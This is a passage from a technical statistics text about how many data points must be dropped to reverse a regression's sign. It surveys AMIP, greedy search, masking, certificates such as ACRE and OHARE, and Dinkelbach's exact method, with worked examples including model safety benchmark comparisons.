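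A result can be fragile even when the data are clean and the model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 points from a correctly specified straight line with normal errors and no outliers. Whenever the errors were large enough relative to the spread of x, dropping under 1% of the points still flipped the sign of the estimated slope. Removing outliers in advance doesn't guarantee a robust result either. In a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor families, the researchers had cut off the highest consumption values among households that were not poor. Dropping 21 of those households (0.55%) in one of the study's two main periods, or 30 (0.70%) in the other, still reverses the estimated benefit to them. For the poor households, whose data the researchers had not trimmed, reversing the estimates requires dropping 3.6% and 6.6%.

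When two models are compared on the same pass/fail items, the number of items that must be dropped to reverse the result depends only on the gap between their totals. Broderick and colleagues argue that the shape varies little in practice, so the signal-to-noise ratio mostly decides whether a result is fragile, but in this case the shape does vary. If the models disagree on more items while the gap stays the same, the noise rises, but each item on which only B was unsafe keeps the same influence score. The shape therefore falls by the same factor as the noise rises, and the two changes cancel, leaving only the signal.

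### How to read a fragile result

Broderick and colleagues do not recommend discarding fragile results. The original estimate remains valid for the population sampled, if the sampling was random. They worry because policymakers apply a study to people who differ somewhat from its participants, and because data always have gaps that are not random. If dropping a few participants would reverse the conclusion, a slightly different population might reverse it too, so readers should treat the result as less general.

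As with the fragility index, though, the most influential set is the worst case. A new population would have to differ from the old one in the particular way that changes the conclusion, and the method doesn't estimate how likely that is. The argument is more convincing when there is a specific reason to suspect those points.

For that reason, the list of influential points may be more useful than its length. Broderick and colleagues suggest looking at what, if anything, makes the points special. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2022) found small influential sets behind published results on the slave trade, microcredit and migration. They add that such sets can reveal a misspecified model or an effect that differs between groups. An evaluator could likewise check whether the listed prompts are mislabelled or all come from one category of harm.

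Collecting more of the same data won't help make a conclusion robust in this sense, because neither the signal nor the noise changes systematically with sample size. Broderick and colleagues conclude that an investigator who needs this robustness would have to ask a different question or study different data.

### Masking in eight points

AMIP goes wrong when high-leverage points sit close together, as a small example with a line through the origin shows. The line's least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx², which has the same sign as Σxy. Sorting the products xy therefore gives the smallest number of points that must be dropped to reverse the sign, and we can compare that number with what each search method returns.

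| Points | x | y | Influence score | Exact fall in slope if one is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Two | 1 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Two | 1 | −3 | −0.019 | −0.019 |
| Two | 1 | −4 | −0.024 | −0.024 |

The products add up to 198 and the squares to 206, so the slope is 0.961. Deleting both points at (10, 10) reduces the sum of the products to −2 and the slope to −0.333. No single deletion reverses the sign, so k_sign is 2.

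AMIP ranks the points at (1, 6) highest, but deleting them lowers the slope only to 0.912. All the positive influence scores together sum to less than 0.09, so AMIP finds no set of any size.

The two distant points mask each other. Each has a leverage of 0.485, and while one of them is present the line stays close to the other. Deleting one lowers the slope by 0.037, but deleting both lowers it by 1.294, about 35 times as much. Hu and colleagues call this amplification and derive a formula for identical points. If a point with leverage h has c copies, counting itself, then deleting all of them has

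c × (1 − h) / (1 − c × h)

times the effect of deleting one. With c = 2 and h = 0.485 this gives the factor of 35. It has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as h approaches 1/c.

Ranking points by the exact effect of deleting each one, instead of by influence score, partly solves the problem. The two distant points then rank first, and refitting without them reveals the flip. But adding up their separate effects without refitting would predict a fall of only 0.073. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) prove in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that as two such points move outwards together, the sum of their separate effects shrinks to zero, while their joint effect approaches a fixed value, which would be 1.33 here.

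### Greedy search

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021) identified masking as a major obstacle to finding influential sets and proposed adaptive algorithms, which recompute the effects as they remove points. Later researchers have most often tested the version based on the stepwise idea of Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. This version computes the exact effect of deleting each remaining point, removes the point with the largest effect, refits, and repeats until the sign changes.

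On the eight points, greedy search first removes one of the two points at (10, 10), because deleting either has the largest single effect, 0.037. The slope falls only to 0.925. With that point gone, the effect of deleting the other point at (10, 10) rises from 0.037 to 1.258. Greedy search removes it next and reaches the correct answer of two points.

Using exact effects matters, as well as recomputing them after each removal. If an analyst recomputes AMIP's influence scores instead, the search first removes a point at (1, 6) and needs three removals in total.

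Greedy search also helps with the opposite of amplification, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Two points may each lower the estimate when deleted alone, yet lower it less together than the stronger one does alone. After the stronger point is deleted, the refitted line can pass on the other side of the weaker one, so deleting that point too raises the estimate again. A list sorted once by individual effect would include both points. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, greedy search finds the best pair in such cases if the strongest single point belongs to that pair.

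### A ninth point

That condition can fail. Add a third point at (10, 10) to the eight above. The products now add up to 298 and the squares to 306, and deleting the three distant points again leaves a slope of −0.333. No two deletions are enough, so k_sign is 3 points. Greedy search proceeds as follows:

| Step | Point removed | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.974 |
| 1 | (1, 6) | 0.957 |
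| 2 | (10, 10) | 0.937 |
| 3 | (10, 10) | 0.876 |
| 4 | (10, 10) | −1.600 |

With three distant points, deleting one lowers the slope by only 0.013 because the other two keep the line close to where it was. Deleting a point at (1, 6) lowers the slope by 0.016, so greedy search deletes that point first. It never restores a deleted point, so it ends up removing four points when three would be enough. Hu and colleagues identify this as the method's basic weakness, because if the most influential single point is not in the most influential set, later steps cannot correct the first deletion.

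In this case, an analyst could restore the removed points one at a time and check the sign, which would show that removing the point at (1, 6) was unnecessary. But in general, a smaller set may consist of entirely different points. The main danger is near-copies, which occur in benchmarks that include many rewordings of one request but cause trouble only if they also have high leverage.

### How the methods compare in tests

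Huang and colleagues tested the methods on data that could arise without anyone designing it to make them fail. They counted a method as failing if dropping some set of at most 1% of the points would reverse the sign, but dropping the set the method proposed did not. This is more lenient than requiring the method to find the smallest such set. They reason that an analyst who learns that 3 points out of 10,000 can reverse a result will be about as worried as one who learns that 2 can.

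One of their data sets has 1,000 points scattered around a line with a slope of −1, plus a single point a million units away in both directions. That point changes the fitted slope to almost exactly +1. Its influence score is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, lower than that of some ordinary points, although deleting it would change the slope by 2. AMIP selected an ordinary point for deletion instead, so the sign stayed the same. Calculating the exact effect of deleting each point solves this case, because only one point has to be removed.

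In another data set, ten points form a separate cluster to the right of the other 1,000. The slope is negative within each group but about 0.5 in the full data set. The two methods that rank the points only once, by influence score or by the exact effect of removing each one alone, both chose eight points from the cluster and two from the main group. The two remaining cluster points kept the slope positive, at 0.28. Greedy search removed exactly the ten cluster points, and the slope became −0.99.

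The same thing happened in real data. Huang and colleagues regressed the activity of one gene on that of another in 65,539 measurements from the visual cortex of mice. Greedy search reversed the sign by removing 172 cells (0.26%), while AMIP removed 656 and left the slope well above zero. In a sample of 340 house sales, greedy search found three houses that determine the sign of the relation between pool area and price, and AMIP did not. For measurements of sparrows, AMIP wrongly predicted that the sign would stay the same, but it had identified the right bird, and refitting without that bird reversed the sign. In two data sets on plants, every method succeeded after a refit.

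The simulated failures with several outliers all involved high-leverage points. Huang and colleagues point out that an ordinary scatter plot would have exposed these points at once, and they recommend plotting the data as well as running greedy search. This suggests that evaluators need to be careful with a regression that adjusts for prompt length if a few prompts are far longer than the rest, because those prompts will have more leverage. In a plain comparison of two models, every item has the same leverage.

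Greedy search did not fail any of their tests, and they found no realistic case in which the exact version failed. It did fail on an artificial example they built, with ten outliers at almost the same point and 1,000 other points that all share the same x value. Without the ten outliers, the slope cannot be estimated, so this is not strictly a sign reversal. Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how large a change each method achieves for a set of a given size. The adaptive method did better than the one-pass method for every set size they tried, in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network.

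Greedy search takes longer than AMIP. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 explanatory variables, AMIP took 0.03 seconds on a laptop and greedy search took 76 seconds. Few evaluators would mind waiting a minute, but the wait could be a problem for slower models, because outside least squares the exact effects may require refitting the model once for every remaining point at every step. Shiffman and colleagues note that AMIP works best with hundreds or, ideally, thousands of observations, and that with few observations an analyst may be able to compute the answer exactly.

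### What a successful search proves

If dropping a set of points and refitting reverses the sign, the size of that set is an upper bound on k_sign. (Broderick and colleagues call their refit a lower bound, but they mean on the largest change that an analyst can produce by dropping a given share of the data.) In the mouse data, dropping 172 cells reverses the sign, so k_sign is at most 172, but dropping some other 100 cells might also reverse it.

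When a search finds no set of points that reverses the result, one may still exist. In the eight-point example, AMIP found no set when removing two points was enough, and in the nine-point example, greedy search returned four points when the answer was three. We could recognise these errors only because the exact count for a line through the origin can be checked by sorting. Most regressions have no such shortcut, so an evaluator who reports from a search that "no set of ten items reverses the result" has shown only that one method found none.

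Showing that no smaller set of points would reverse the result requires a mathematical proof. Since 2022, researchers have developed algorithms for least squares that prove lower bounds on the number of points that must be dropped. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a fast method that finds the most influential set itself for some problems with a single coefficient.

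## Proving that no small set reverses the result, 2022 to 2024

Even without numerical errors, a search gives only an upper bound on how many observations must be dropped to change a conclusion, so failing to find a small set does not prove that none exists. Nicholas Eubank and Adriane Fresh ran AMIP on their study of incarceration in the American South after the 1965 Voting Rights Act and reported that at least 19% of their 504 observations would have to be dropped before the conclusion changed. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found a set of 28 observations, under 6%, that changes it. Their own version of AMIP found a set of 33, so they suspect that numerical errors in the older software explain much of the difference.

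A certificate is a proof that no set of up to a given number of items can reverse the sign when dropped. The counting argument for the 200-item comparison in the first section is a certificate that rules out all roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ sets of 12 items without examining any of them.

The method works for paired comparisons because removing some items doesn't change the paired differences of the others. In a regression with control variables, removing one point changes the effect of removing the next, so a proof has to account for every combination of removed points.

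### Removing parts of points

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, made the problem easier by letting the analyst remove part of a point. Each point i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1. What they call the finite-sample stability is the smallest value of

Σ (1 − w_i)

for which a weighted least-squares fit gives a coefficient of exactly zero.

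The fractional number can never be larger than the sign-flip count, k_sign. Suppose that deleting some set of points turns a positive coefficient negative. If the analyst instead lowers the weights of those points gradually from 1 to 0, the coefficient must pass through zero before the weights reach 0. A lower bound on the fractional number is therefore also a lower bound on k_sign, and the analyst can round it up because k_sign is a whole number.

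The stability and k_sign are usually close. In the eight-point example from the previous section, removing one distant point and 98% of the other brings the slope to zero, so the stability is 1.98 and k_sign is 2. In the 200-item comparison they are 12 and 13, because the stability requires only a tie. In real data on a Moroccan loan programme, Moitra and Rohatgi's method gives a stability between 10.4 and 10.5, and k_sign is exactly 11 households.

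### Covering every possible fit

Suppose a regression has d coefficients. Set the one of interest to zero and guess values for the other d − 1. Every residual e_i is then a known number, and the guess is a weighted least-squares fit if

Σ w_i x_i e_i = 0

for every explanatory variable x. These equations are linear in the weights. Finding the weights that satisfy them while removing as little as possible is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. For a line through the origin there is nothing to guess, and the linear program amounts to sorting the products xy. With control variables, the difficulty lies in the infinite number of possible guesses.

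Moitra and Rohatgi's net algorithm tries many guesses, solves the linear program for each, and keeps the smallest answer. Each answer comes with weights that bring the coefficient to zero, so the result is always an upper bound on the stability. This bound is close to the true value only if the guesses are dense enough and the data satisfy a condition that is hard to check.

Their partition algorithm provides the certificate. It works as follows:

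1. Divide the space of guesses into regions so that, within each region, no residual changes sign and most residuals barely change in size.
2. Replace each product w_i × e_i with a single new variable, which makes the constraints linear even though the guess can now vary within the region.
3. Treat the sizes of the residuals as fixed when adding up how much weight has gone, and solve one linear program per region.
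4. Take the smallest answer over all regions.

Because the regions span the whole space, the check covers every possible fit. The computation required grows with the number of regions, which increases very fast with the number of coefficients.

| Algorithm | Running time for n points and d coefficients | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | n^O(d³) | none |
| Partition | roughly n^(d + constant) | 12εn + 1 points |
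| Net | (√d / εδ²)^d × a polynomial in n | 3εn + 1 points |

Here ε is a tolerance and δ describes the data. The partition guarantee requires that no choice of coefficients fits more than a share ε of the points almost perfectly, and the net algorithm needs a stronger version of the same condition. Pass/fail benchmarks violate both conditions. In the 200-item comparison, the paired difference is zero on 172 items, so a coefficient of zero fits 86% of the data perfectly. The guaranteed error is then larger than the size of the data set.

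Some of this running time is unavoidable for exact answers. Moitra and Rohatgi prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can always compute the stability in time n^o(d), meaning n to a power that grows more slowly than d. (The hypothesis is a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time.) Their proof starts from the hard problem of finding how many of n linear equations in d unknowns can hold at once. They turn each equation into a data point so that a coefficient of 1 on the variable of interest fits every point perfectly. The coefficient can be zero only if the other variables also fit every remaining point perfectly, which means that the corresponding equations all hold together. The fewest points to remove is therefore n minus the largest number of compatible equations, so a fast algorithm for computing stability would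 also solve the equation problem quickly.

The result concerns exact answers on worst-case data, so it does not rule out methods that are fast on ordinary data or that accept a gap between the bounds.

### House prices in Boston

For their experiments, Moitra and Rohatgi simplified both algorithms so that the bounds hold for any data, but the bounds are no longer guaranteed to be close together. They used a standard data set of 506 census tracts around Boston and regressed house prices on every ordered pair of 13 features. In 116 of the 156 regressions, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Removing fewer than ten tracts eliminates some effects, while others provably survive the removal of more than half the data. Each regression contained only two features and no constant, which may explain some of the very stable results. Without a constant, a feature that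 is always positive, such as the number of rooms, also has to account for the general level of prices.

In a regression with three features, greedy search and the net algorithm both found sets of 38 to 40 tracts (about 8%) whose removal cancels the effect of zoning land for large lots. The certificate gave a lower bound of 22.4, so at least 23 tracts must be removed to cancel the effect.

Greedy search did much worse when the only control was the crime rate. It removed 90% of the tracts, whereas the net algorithm removed 27% and the certificate was 8%. The 27% were exactly the tracts with land zoned for large lots. Without them the zoning variable is zero everywhere, so its effect cannot be estimated. Moitra and Rohatgi's definition counts this as a coefficient of zero, but an analyst who requires the sign to reverse would not accept that set.

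They also constructed a case in which the coefficient can be estimated throughout. One outlier hides the influence of 30 others, and greedy search removed 97 points when about 17 were enough. They used the weaker of the two versions of greedy search described in the previous section, which recalculates influence scores after each removal rather than the exact effects of deletion.

### Optimisation software and a special case

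Freund and Hopkins gave the same equations to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi repeatedly splits the space of possible coefficients and discards any part that provably cannot contain a smaller set than the best found so far. If it finishes, the upper and lower bounds are equal. On the Boston regressions, the bounds were within 1% of each other in more than 90% of cases, and all 156 took about eight minutes on a laptop. For the incarceration study, which has 48 coefficients, Gurobi produced no useful lower bound.

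Such certificates also depend on correct software. In the Mexican loan trial, removing one household reverses the sign, but Gurobi at first reported that every household had to be removed, and labeled this a proven optimum. Freund and Hopkins noticed the error and added a constraint that corrected it.

They also found a fast exact method for regressions whose only explanatory variable is a yes/no indicator, such as which of two models produced a response. For each way of dividing k removals between the two groups, the best choice is to drop the highest scores from the group with the higher average and the lowest scores from the other. The method checks every division and finds the smallest k that reverses the result. For the 200-item comparison without item fixed effects, this gives the 14 scores calculated in the first section. The running time for n scores is proportional to n log n, so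 the method can handle millions of scores.

### A certificate from averages

For regressions with more variables, Freund and Hopkins tried an approach that needs much less computation. They call it the spectral algorithm because it uses the singular values of matrices. It depends on two averages over the data, C₁ and C₂. C₁ measures how far large residuals coincide with large values of the explanatory variables. C₂ measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme points. For a single variable x, C₂ is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², and with several variables it has to cover every combination of them. A normally distributed variable with mean zero has a C₂ of about 3.

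If an analyst removes a share α of the points, the variation in any direction falls by at most a fraction √(C₂α). The removed residuals also have a limited combined pull, which depends on √(C₁α). Putting the two limits together shows that moving a coefficient from c to zero requires removing at least the share

c² / (s√C₁ + c√C₂)²

where c is positive and s depends on the spread of the explanatory variables.

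For the 200 paired differences, c is 0.06, C₁ is their variance of about 0.136, and s and C₂ are both 1. The formula gives 1.95%, or 3.9 items, so at least four items must be dropped to reverse the result. The true minimum is 13. The bound is low because it uses only the variance of the differences, and the same variance could come from a few items with very large differences.

The spectral algorithm worked best on artificial data. Freund and Hopkins generated 1,000 points with four normally distributed variables and a clear linear trend. The algorithm certified that at least 102 points must be removed to reverse the result, while neither Gurobi nor Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithm produced a useful lower bound. The smallest set that any search found to reverse the result had 409 points. On the real data, the spectral algorithm never certified a lower bound above three points.

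Indicator variables show why it fails. If a variable is 1 for a share p of the points and 0 for the rest, then C₂ is at least 1/p, and the certified share is always below p. A category with eight members therefore limits the certificate to fewer than eight points, however clear the result is.

### ACRE: bounding what influence scores leave out

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, produced the first useful certificates for real regressions with dozens or hundreds of coefficients. Their basic algorithm, ACRE (Algorithm for Certifying Robustness Efficiently), starts from the influence scores that AMIP adds up. These scores would predict the effect of removing a set exactly if the matrix XᵀX, which describes the spread of the explanatory variables, stayed the same. It changes when points leave, so the true fall in the coefficient is

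sum of the influence scores + correction

The largest possible sum for k points comes from sorting, as in AMIP. The correction is harder, but for small sets it is usually much smaller, so a rough limit on it is good enough. ACRE uses

correction ≤ M₁ × M₂ / (1 − M₃)

in which M₁ limits the combined pull of the removed residuals, M₂ limits the change in XᵀX that affects the chosen coefficient, and M₃ limits the share of the variation that the analyst can remove in any direction. If M₃ reaches 1, the formula gives no limit.

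All three limits come from the same geometric problem of choosing k out of n vectors (lists of numbers) so that their sum is as long as possible. The squared length of the sum equals the sum of all k² products between pairs of chosen vectors. Finding the best set is hard, so ACRE pairs each vector with the k vectors that give the largest products, even if no single set contains them all. The resulting total may be too high but is never too low, so it gives the upper bound that the proof needs.

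In the 200-item comparison, with each paired difference as one data point, the 12 highest influence scores add up to 0.0564, and the correction is at most 0.0036. Dropping 12 items therefore cannot lower the coefficient by more than 0.06, its full value, so reversing the result requires dropping at least 13. ACRE certifies the exact count here, while the spectral formula certified four.

The bounds hold for any data set. They are close together if the rows are independent draws from a distribution without very heavy tails, the errors are normal, and k is not too large. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, under these conditions, the ratio between the upper and lower limits on the change exceeds 1 by about (d + k√d)/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) tested this on simulated data sets of 1,000 points. With one explanatory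 variable and up to 5% of the points removed, ACRE's limit was at most 1.3 times their theoretical minimum. With 200 variables, the limit became very loose once they removed more than about 3% of the points.

The running time grows with the square of the number of rows rather than exponentially with the number of coefficients. The program can handle about 30,000 rows and 1,000 columns on one processor core with less than 64 gigabytes of memory.

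### Why indicator variables cause trouble

ACRE alone gives poor certificates for many published regressions because they contain indicator variables, with one column of zeros and ones for each country, region or household type. Luis Martinez's Nightlights study, for example, uses satellite measurements of light at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, and its regression has an indicator for every country. Montenegro has only eight rows. If an analyst removes all eight, Montenegro's column contains only zeros, its coefficient has no unique value, and M₃ reaches 1. ACRE can therefore rule out reversals only when at most seven rows are removed.

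Item fixed effects cause the same problem in an extreme form. With two models, each item has two scores, so removing both empties that item's column. Applied to the table of single scores, ACRE could prove at most that removing any one score would not reverse the result.

Losing Montenegro's column need not affect the coefficient of interest, but a certificate must prove that it doesn't. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that a regression with a rare indicator is always extremely close to a fragile one. Once the few rows with a 1 are removed, tiny changes to the zeros in that column can produce almost any value for the other coefficients. They give an example in which the sign survives the removal of any 158 points, but a small perturbation of the data makes the sign extremely fragile. A method whose output changes smoothly with the data cannot distinguish the original dataset from the perturbed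 one.

Their second algorithm, OHARE, avoids the problem by eliminating the indicators first. It subtracts the category average from each row's value for the outcome and each of the other variables. Least squares on the adjusted data then gives exactly the same coefficient of interest without any indicator columns. For two models on shared items, this is the same cancellation that reduces two scores to a paired difference.

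Removing a row now has a direct effect and an indirect one, because it changes the average that OHARE subtracts from the remaining rows of its category. Removing all of a category's rows has no indirect effect, because no rows remain. OHARE computes an upper bound on both effects for every category and every possible number of removals from it. It then uses dynamic programming, adding one category at a time, to find the worst way to divide k removals among the categories. For Nightlights the certificate rises to 29, meaning that at least 29 rows must be removed to reverse the result.

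OHARE treats only one set of indicators in this way, so rare categories in several sets at once remain a problem. The proof that its bounds are close together also requires reasonably large categories, and an item with two scores is too small a category. Its certificates would still be valid for such data but might be low.

### What the certificates show

Rubinstein and Hopkins applied OHARE to 14 regressions from three studies: Nightlights, the Progresa cash payments in Mexico and the Oregon Medicaid lottery. These are some of the results:

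| Regression | Rows | Smallest set found | At least this many must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash payments, non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash payments, non-poor, period 9 | 3,769 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash payments, poor, period 8 | 10,781 | 224 | 119 |
| Cash payments, poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |
| Oregon, days without health problems | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

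In the second row the bounds are equal, so the sign-flip count is exactly five households. We learn little about the programme from this count, because the estimated effect was negative and, as Azar and colleagues point out, not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

In the other rows, the true count lies between the two numbers. For Nightlights it is at least 29 and at most 110, so deleting 20 data rows cannot reverse the sign, whichever rows they are. If a reviewer doubts 60 specific data rows, the bounds do not show whether deleting them would reverse the sign, but refitting without them would.

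A wide gap can mean that the search missed a smaller set or that the proof was too cautious, and an analyst cannot tell which from the two numbers alone. A low certificate is therefore not evidence that a result is fragile. There is evidence for both explanations. In the seven loan trials for which Freund and Hopkins computed exact counts, greedy search had found the exact count every time and AMIP had found it five times. On about a fifth of the Boston regressions, however, these searches returned sets at least 20 tracts larger than Gurobi's.

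Sometimes an analyst can find out why a certificate is conservative. OHARE's first certificates for the poor households were low, and Rubinstein and Hopkins traced the problem to about 50 households, under 0.5% of the sample, that accounted for more than 80% of the variation in land ownership. They replaced land area with a logarithmic measure, which raised the certificates. They had also removed 921 records with missing or invalid entries. The certificates in the table therefore apply to slightly altered regressions, and an evaluator who makes similar changes should report those changes with the certificate.

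Certificates for separate regressions can also be combined. In the Oregon study, the estimated effect of having Medicaid is the lottery's effect on health divided by its effect on enrolment. For the measure "health not poor", OHARE certifies that it takes at least 752 removals to reverse the sign of the enrolment effect and at least 40 to reverse the sign of the health effect. The ratio cannot change sign unless one of these effects does, so reversing its sign also takes at least 40 removals.

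### Beyond least squares

All of these certificates apply to least squares or to estimates built from it. The most important omission for safety evaluations is logistic regression, which many analysts prefer for pass/fail scores. Its predictions are curved functions of the coefficients, which rules out both Moitra and Rohatgi's division of the space into regions with straight boundaries and the exact formula for the effect of deletion that ACRE uses. Rubinstein and Hopkins name logistic regression as a next step.

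Work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have filled this gap. Azar and colleagues prove results only for least squares, and those results hold with high probability for data of a certain kind, so they are not certificates for a particular data set. They also refitted the cash-payment regressions with a Huber loss, which limits the influence of large residuals. In the period 9 regression for non-poor households, greedy search then had to remove 124 households instead of 21 to reverse the sign. That suggests a sturdier result, but 124 is again only an upper bound. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) does prove lower bounds, but for a related problem in which an attacker tampers with training data to change a classifier's prediction for one test case, not the sign of a coefficient. On a census data set, the median bound was zero, although the bound exceeded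 500 for 5% of cases.

An evaluator can fit least squares to the same zeros and ones and certify the resulting coefficient, but the certificate does not apply to the logistic coefficient. An exception is when two models are compared on the same pass/fail items with item fixed effects. The least-squares and logistic estimates then have the same sign, so the proof by counting holds for both.

The certificates also cover only the sign of a result, and only the deletion of data. ACRE can bound how far a coefficient moves relative to its original confidence interval, but it does not recalculate the standard error, so it cannot certify that a result will stay statistically significant. It also does not cover corrected scores. In the 200-item comparison, reversing the result takes 13 deletions, but correcting both scores on seven items can also reverse it.

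## Exact sets, and how much influence chance alone produces

A search gives an upper bound on the sign-flip count, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In regressions with many control variables, the two bounds are often far apart. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig close this gap for a single coefficient if the analyst does not refit the control variables after removing data.

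### The effect of a deletion as a ratio

An analyst can take the control variables out of a regression before estimating the coefficient of interest. Regress the explanatory variable x on the controls and keep the residuals, x̃. Do the same with the outcome y to get ỹ. Least squares of ỹ on x̃ alone then gives the same coefficient as the full regression:

β̂ = Σ x̃ỹ / Σ x̃²

Let r = ỹ − β̂x̃ be the residual that remains. Least squares chooses β̂ so that Σ x̃r is zero over the whole data set. If the deleted points contribute an amount W to that sum, the kept points must contribute −W. Dividing by the kept points' Σ x̃² gives the change in the coefficient:

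fall in the coefficient = W / G, where W = Σ x̃r over the deleted points and G = Σ x̃² over the kept points

This is exact for a set of any size. A set can be influential because its W is large, or because dropping it removes so much of the variation in x̃ that G becomes small. AMIP divides the same W by Σ x̃² over all the points, so it underestimates the effect of high-leverage points.

### Dinkelbach's method on eight points

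To find the set of k points with the largest ratio, Konrad and Kuschnig use a method for maximizing ratios that Dinkelbach published in 1967. (Isbell and Marlow had applied it earlier to ratios of linear functions, according to *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025).) It replaces one hard question with a series of easy ones. Guess a value η and ask whether any set of k points lowers the coefficient by more than η. Since G is positive, W/G > η is the same as W − ηG > 0, which rearranges to

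Σ (x̃r + ηx̃²) over the deleted points > η × Σ x̃² over all points

The right-hand side is the same for every set and the left-hand side is a plain sum, so the best set is the k points with the highest scores x̃r + ηx̃². If that set passes, its ratio becomes the new η and the analyst sorts again. If it doesn't, no set passes, and the current η is the largest possible fall.

The eight points on which AMIP failed earlier show how this works. The line goes through the origin, so there are no controls to take out. The slope is 0.961, and we want to find the best pair of points to delete.

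| Points | x̃r | x̃² | Score at η = 0 | Score at η = 0.049 | Score at η = 1.294 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at (10, 10) | 3.88 | 100 | 3.88 | 8.82 | 133.3 |
| Two at (1, 6) | 5.04 | 1 | 5.04 | 5.09 | 6.33 |
| Two at (1, −3) | −3.96 | 1 | −3.96 | −3.91 | −2.67 |
| Two at (1, −4) | −4.96 | 1 | −4.96 | −4.91 | −3.67 |

At η = 0, the method ranks points as AMIP does and selects the two at (1, 6). Their ratio is 10.08/204 = 0.049. When η is set to this value, the points at (10, 10) move to the top because of their large x̃². Their ratio is 7.77/6 = 1.294. A third sort selects the same pair, so the method stops with the two points that mask each other. On the nine points where greedy search failed, it finds the correct three just as quickly.

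### One sort for a sign flip

Reversing a sign is easier than finding the largest change. The coefficient on the kept points is Σ x̃ỹ divided by Σ x̃², and because the denominator is always positive, the sign depends only on Σ x̃ỹ. Deleting points in descending order of x̃ỹ until the remaining products sum to less than zero therefore gives the smallest set that reverses a positive coefficient. The same sorting gave the count for lines through the origin, and regressing out the controls first extends it to larger regressions.

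The shortcut is also consistent with Dinkelbach's method. A sign flip is a fall of more than β̂, so we use the score at η = β̂, which is x̃r + β̂x̃² = x̃ỹ.

### What happens when the controls are refitted

All of this is exact only if x̃ and ỹ keep their full-data values. Dropping the points and rerunning the regression also re-estimates the controls, which changes x̃ and ỹ for the remaining points.

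When the comparison of two models on 200 items includes item fixed effects, an item on which only B was unsafe has two scores, each with a product of 0.25. The products over all 400 scores add up to 6, so the sort gives 25 as the number of single scores that must be dropped. The true number is 13, because an item with only one score left no longer contributes to the comparison. If the analyst drops whole items instead, each of these items removes 0.5 from the sum when dropped, and the sort gives 13 items. This is correct because each item's constant depends only on its own scores, so dropping one item doesn't change the residuals of the others.

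The error can also go the other way, and dropping the reported set may not reverse the sign after a refit. An analyst who refits the controls should therefore treat the set as a candidate and check it, as with the result of any other search.

Konrad and Kuschnig also study the case where flexible machine-learning methods estimate the effects of the controls. They prove that, under certain stability conditions, as the sample grows and k stays fixed, the largest change approaches the value it would have if the true effects were known. Recovering the right points is harder, because two sets with nearly equal effects can easily swap ranks. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 points, the method reliably recovered sets with strong influence but often missed the right points when influence was moderate.

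### Speed and accuracy

Konrad and Kuschnig checked the method against trying every set, which is feasible for up to 50 points and sets of up to three. In more than 10,000 simulated data sets for each of several difficult designs, the method always found the best set, while greedy search sometimes did not. The method was also fast, selecting 100,000 points out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds, while greedy search took about that long to select 50 out of 10,000. The method needed a median of three sorts and never more than six in this test.

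They then returned to the seven small-loan trials. Removing 15 households or fewer reverses the sign in every trial, whereas AMIP had needed 16 in Mongolia. The best set of a given size often does not contain the best smaller set, and greedy search cannot account for this. In most trials greedy search still produced nearly as large a change as the best set, but in Mongolia one early choice left it well short of the best result at every larger set size.

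The method requires an effect that can be written as this ratio. Logistic regression doesn't have one, so it still needs an approximation.

### How influential should the most influential set be?

Every data set, even one drawn from a perfect normal distribution, has a most influential set. Identifying that set exactly is not enough to show whether anything is wrong with it.

An ordinary significance test is not valid here, because the analyst chose the set for being extreme. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) give an example in their conference slides for *Testing Most Influential Sets*. The influence of the most influential household in the Mongolian loan trial would have a p-value of 0.0017 if that household had been picked at random. But it was picked as the most extreme of 961 households, and correcting for just 30 comparisons raises the p-value above 0.05.

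The right comparison is with the largest influence that chance would produce. In the paper itself, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) derive its distribution from extreme-value theory, which describes the maximum of many random quantities. Two distributions matter here:

- The Gumbel distribution has a tail that falls exponentially. It applies when both the explanatory variable and the residuals have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. It also applies when the set grows with the sample but remains a vanishing share of it, because a sum of many terms behaves like a normal variable (provided that the products of x and the residual have finite variance).
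- The Fréchet distribution has a tail that falls only as a power. It applies to sets of fixed size when either x or the residuals have heavy tails. Its shape parameter, ξ, is the tail exponent of whichever is heavier. If ξ is 5, influence twice as large is about 32 times rarer, far out in the tail.

Under a Fréchet distribution, then, a handful of points can have an enormous effect without any error in the data.

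### The test

For a set of k points with influence δ, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate how heavy the tails of x and the residuals are, and choose the Gumbel or the Fréchet distribution accordingly.
2. Put the suspected set aside and divide the rest of the sample into M blocks.
3. Find the most influential set in each block, using greedy search, and fit the distribution's location a and scale b to these maxima. For the Gumbel, add b × log M to the location, because the maximum of a whole sample tends to be larger than that of one block.
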